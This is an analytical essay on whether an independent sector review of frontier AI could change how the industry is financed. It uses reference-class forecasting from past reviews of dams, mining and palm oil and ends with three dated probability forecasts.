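Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI development from the profits of other businesses, mainly advertising. They therefore do not need a lender's approval to train a model, although their shareholders can object.

OpenAI and Anthropic have relied much more on selling shares. Some of their largest investors are also their suppliers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and sells it computing power, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. An investor that earns money whenever the company trains a model has less reason to make its support depend on a critical review.

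In frontier AI, debt mostly pays for data centres. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl arranged about $27 billion for one in Louisiana, through a joint venture that owns the buildings and leases them to Meta. Lenders to such a project worry mainly about whether the tenant will keep paying rent. They could also require an external auditor to report that the tenant's AI safeguards work before they release each instalment of a loan, much as some lenders to dams require an environmental plan. No lender is publicly known to have done so.

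Investors set conditions when something matters to them, but two conditions on investment in OpenAI in 2025 did not concern the results of safety reviews. In September, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought new computing capacity into use. SoftBank, which led a funding round that year, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of 2025.

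Insurers have moved a little further, but at the edge of the industry. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. This gives companies that sell or use agents a financial reason to pass, but it does not affect whether a developer can raise money to train a new model. Some larger insurers have instead tried to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

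State officials came closest to tying frontier AI's financing to a safety condition. OpenAI's investors wanted it to restructure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have blocked this. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, the attorneys general used this power to obtain commitments on safety and security decisions, over which OpenAI's non-profit parent kept full control. They had the most influence before they let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The campaign now wants them to hold the non-profit responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but that happened after OpenAI had restructured.

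## What past reviews can and cannot forecast about AI

Nobody has set up a sector review of frontier AI, so evidence on whether one would change how the industry raises money has to come from other industries. One way to use it is reference-class forecasting, which means gathering similar past cases, counting how they turned out, and adjusting for whatever makes the new case different.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped a team in Israel write a school curriculum. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, its curriculum expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams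 when he made his first estimate, but he had thought only about his own team's plan.

The method needs many cases of the same kind. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost an average of 45 per cent more than planners forecast, so someone budgeting $1 billion for a new line could start from about $1.45 billion. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) recommend using at least 20 to 30 past projects, and they had 63 for light rail, but there are only five main sector reviews.

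### Counting the five reviews

A review counts as a success only if the body that commissioned it adopted its standards and the review made a lasting change to financing, measured at five and ten years.

| Review and year of report | Standards adopted? | Financing different after five years? | After ten years? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams, 2000 | No: the World Bank refused the guidelines | No sign in the Bank's lending | No sign in the Bank's lending | Failure |
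| Mining companies' own, 2002 | In part | Unknown | Unknown | Failure (uncertain) |
| Oil, gas and mining, 2003 | Mostly not | No | Doubtful: the Bank limited coal from 2013, probably for other reasons | Failure |
| Palm oil, 2011 | Yes | Yes: the IFC processed no new investments for two years | Probably: the framework was in force, but approvals are unknown | Success (uncertain) |
| Mine waste, 2020 | Yes | Unclear: companies changed their practice, but there is little evidence on financing | Due in August 2030 | Unfinished, so not yet a success |

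The verdict on the palm oil review is the most generous, because the IFC began its retreat before the review had written any standards, and the World Bank Group had not intended that retreat. The verdict on the mining companies' review may be too harsh, because nobody seems to have measured whether that review changed investment.

The commissioning bodies fully adopted only standards that they had written themselves or had a say in. Emil Salim and the dam commissioners could publish without the World Bank's agreement, and the Bank refused their main demands. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly observes that governments adopted the nuclear weapons controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones. Adoption may therefore mean that the standards required little.

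One way to turn the count into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a handful of cases cannot produce a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (1 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent

If the mine waste standard succeeds, the estimate is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If palm oil was really a failure and mine waste does not succeed either, it is 1/7, or 14 per cent. Leaving out mine waste as unfinished gives 2/6, or 33 per cent. One debatable verdict can move the estimate by 14 percentage points.

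Five cases are too few for a precise answer, even if every verdict is right. Under the rule's assumptions, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true success rate lies between about 6 and 58 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the rule treats the reviews as independent and some of them are linked. The World Bank commissioned or helped to commission three of them, and the trade body that co-convened the mine waste review grew out of the mining companies' own review.

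These five are also the reviews that people still write about. If most forgotten reviews changed nothing, the true success rate is lower than the rate among these five. But reviews that succeeded without controversy may also have attracted little attention.

A forecaster can get a larger sample by accepting less similar cases. The RSPB, a British conservation charity, assessed more than 150 voluntary environmental schemes. Howe (2015), in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation*, reports that over 80 per cent did poorly on at least one measure, most set unambitious targets, and low participation undermined many schemes. A scheme could do poorly on one measure and well on the rest, so the 80 per cent figure is not a failure rate. The RSPB was also arguing against a British policy of regulating only as a last resort. Still, its results give no reason to raise the estimate above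 29 per cent.

### How frontier AI differs from dams and mines

The last step is to adjust for differences. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that adjusting without objective evidence may bring back the optimism that the method was meant to remove. Edinburgh's tram planners relied on an untested contracting strategy to reduce budget risk, and the tram cost 52 per cent more than planned. Nobody has measured how much each of the following conditions affects a sector review, so the evidence supports a direction for each adjustment but not a size.

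**Number of developers.** Frontier AI has few developers, which raises the estimate. Six companies signed the White House accord, while the dam commission's recommendations were meant for the owners and funders of dams all over the world. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), from a research group that studies AI risk, found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, but concluded that such efforts were more likely in a small field. A small group can still be hard to unite, however. If each of six companies had an independent 80 per cent chance of adopting a standard, the chance that all six would adopt it is:

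0.8⁶ = 26 per cent

The World Bank's approval brought in other funders for some dams. Frontier AI has several kinds of funder, and none can bring in the others this way. A review would therefore have to persuade funders with different interests, which lowers the estimated chance that it would lastingly change how AI is financed.

**Dependence on outside money.** Coal companies were vulnerable to banks' exclusions because they depended on debt, whereas Google and Meta can fund much of their AI development themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors, but those investors have a reason to refuse to impose terms that would apply only to these two companies and so help richer competitors. This condition probably lowers the estimate more than any other, since the forecast is about financing.

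**Rivals.** Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe AI development as a tragedy of the commons, in which restraint by one developer is futile because the others continue. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits this description. The problem resembles replacement finance for dams and lowers the estimate. It may be slightly less severe in AI, because only a few companies can replace a leading developer, whereas a government can sometimes finish a dam with its own money.

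**Speed.** The dam commission worked for thirty months. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose a two-year review starts by drafting rules for models that cost at least $100 million to train. By the time it reports, a company could train an equally capable model for about $10 million and escape the rules. This lowers the estimate for an AI review, but fast development also has the advantage that an AI developer could apply a new standard to its next model, while a lender may spend years paying for dams designed before a review.

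Harm from frontier AI is harder to see than harm from dams, and people disagree more about it. The deaths at Brumadinho led to a standard for mine tailings within about 18 months, and families displaced by dams campaigned for decades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that several scholars see no consensus on AI's risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. The attack on Hugging Face was public, but it left no community with a lasting claim for compensation. For now, this lowers the estimated chance that a review would lastingly change how AI is financed, but a deadly accident could quickly raise it.

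**Verification.** Inspectors can visit a mine waste dam, though they can be wrong, as at Brumadinho. AI companies control what evaluators see, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the standards for medical trials or aircraft. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. This lowers the estimate for standards about how models behave more than for standards about chips and data centres, which outsiders can count, though chips are harder to detect than radioactive material.

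Only the small number of developers clearly raises the estimate. The other conditions lower it, but they overlap, so reducing it separately for each would count some problems twice. A reasonable guess is that a review of frontier AI, if someone set one up, would have about a 15 per cent chance of lastingly changing how the industry is financed, though anything from 5 to 40 per cent would be easy to defend. The chance of changing how companies test their models and report on them is probably higher, since mining companies improved their safety practice with little sign that their financing changed.

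### Is this more than an analogy?

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that people often claim the authority of reference-class forecasting for much weaker methods. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the similarities weak. One way to tell them apart is to treat the comparison as an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Frontier AI differs from dams, mines and plantations in this way, since those all occupy land, harm people who live nearby and take years to build. By this test, the figure of 29 per cent comes from an analogy, despite the arithmetic behind it.

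Any forecast from precedent may also miss extreme outcomes that have never happened before, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges. Many people worry that AI could cause such outcomes.

Hausenloy and Dennis object to copying institutions. They examined four that people often propose as models for governing AI, and concluded that none could be "copy-pasted":

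- the International Atomic Energy Agency has experience of inspections, but it deals with states rather than companies, and its joint research projects take at least one to two years;
- CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools scientists and equipment but does not govern anyone;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization can harmonise standards, but it depends on a treaty that would be very hard to negotiate for AI;
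- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change builds agreement among experts but cannot enforce anything.

They did not consider sector reviews, which also work slowly and cannot enforce their recommendations. *International AI Institutions* adds that people who draw analogies with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed. Governments now often prefer extending existing rules and institutions to creating new ones. The dam commission, too, began when the World Bank had more influence over some borrowers than it has today.

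The best reply is that a mechanism can be useful even if the institution around it is not. Ho and colleagues separate tasks, such as setting standards, helping companies follow them and monitoring compliance, from the bodies that might do them. An AI regulator could borrow the mine waste review's deadlines and site-by-site disclosure without setting up a similar review. It could also adopt the IFC's idea of a permanent complaints body.

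Differences between industries can also be informative. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that some used that history as a warning and many were not looking for a model to copy. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. One of the works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. John Briscoe made a similar complaint about rich countries that discouraged others from building dams. Standards written by the leading American AI companies could meet the same objection, even though software has little in common with atomic energy or dams.

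Vermeer argues that controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes large resources to develop and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes widely accessible, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. People can check which of these conditions hold as the technology develops.

The most encouraging examples are aviation and nuclear power. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both. But regulators can ground aircraft and shut down reactors, so these cases are better evidence for voluntary bodies that work alongside the law than for voluntary bodies alone.

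The reply answers the claim that past reviews have no lessons for AI, but it does not justify the probability. There is even less evidence for any single mechanism than for reviews as a whole. Of the five, only the mine waste review combined fixed deadlines with disclosure for each site. That combination may also not work for AI, because a waste dam stays in place for decades, while a company may withdraw a model before anyone has finished assessing it. The record is therefore more useful for deciding how to design a review of frontier AI than for predicting whether it would work.

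### Three forecasts

It is still possible to make forecasts that later events could prove wrong. The probabilities below are judgements based on the record up to December 2026.

There is a 90 per cent chance that no sector review of frontier AI will have published its final report by 31 December 2028. A review counts only if it gives the industry's critics a share in the decisions, so the report due from American officials in February 2027 would not count. The dam commission reported 43 months after the Gland workshop. Even a review that moved as fast as the mine waste standard did would have to start by the middle of 2027 to finish in time.

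There is a 60 per cent chance that, by 30 June 2027, at least four of the six companies that signed the White House accord will have publicly named an external auditor or evaluator for their frontier models. This estimate draws on mining, where about two-thirds of the companies' waste sites reportedly met deadlines that carried no penalty. The same share of six companies is four. Anthropic and OpenAI have already named evaluators, so only two more companies would need to. The main reason for doubt is that the accord calls for companies to hire an auditor but does not clearly require them to name it. If three or fewer have named one by then, voluntary deadlines probably work less well in AI than in mining, or companies are keeping their auditors' names private.

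There is an 80 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2029, none of the world's 20 largest banks will have published a rule that makes loans to frontier AI developers, or for their data centres, depend on an external evaluator's findings about the safety of the developers' models. No lender is publicly known to impose such a condition now. A single rule from one of these banks would prove the forecast wrong, and that could happen quickly, because ten banks were enough to launch the Equator Principles. If the bank also applied the rule to its loans, that would be a good reason to raise the 15 per cent estimate.
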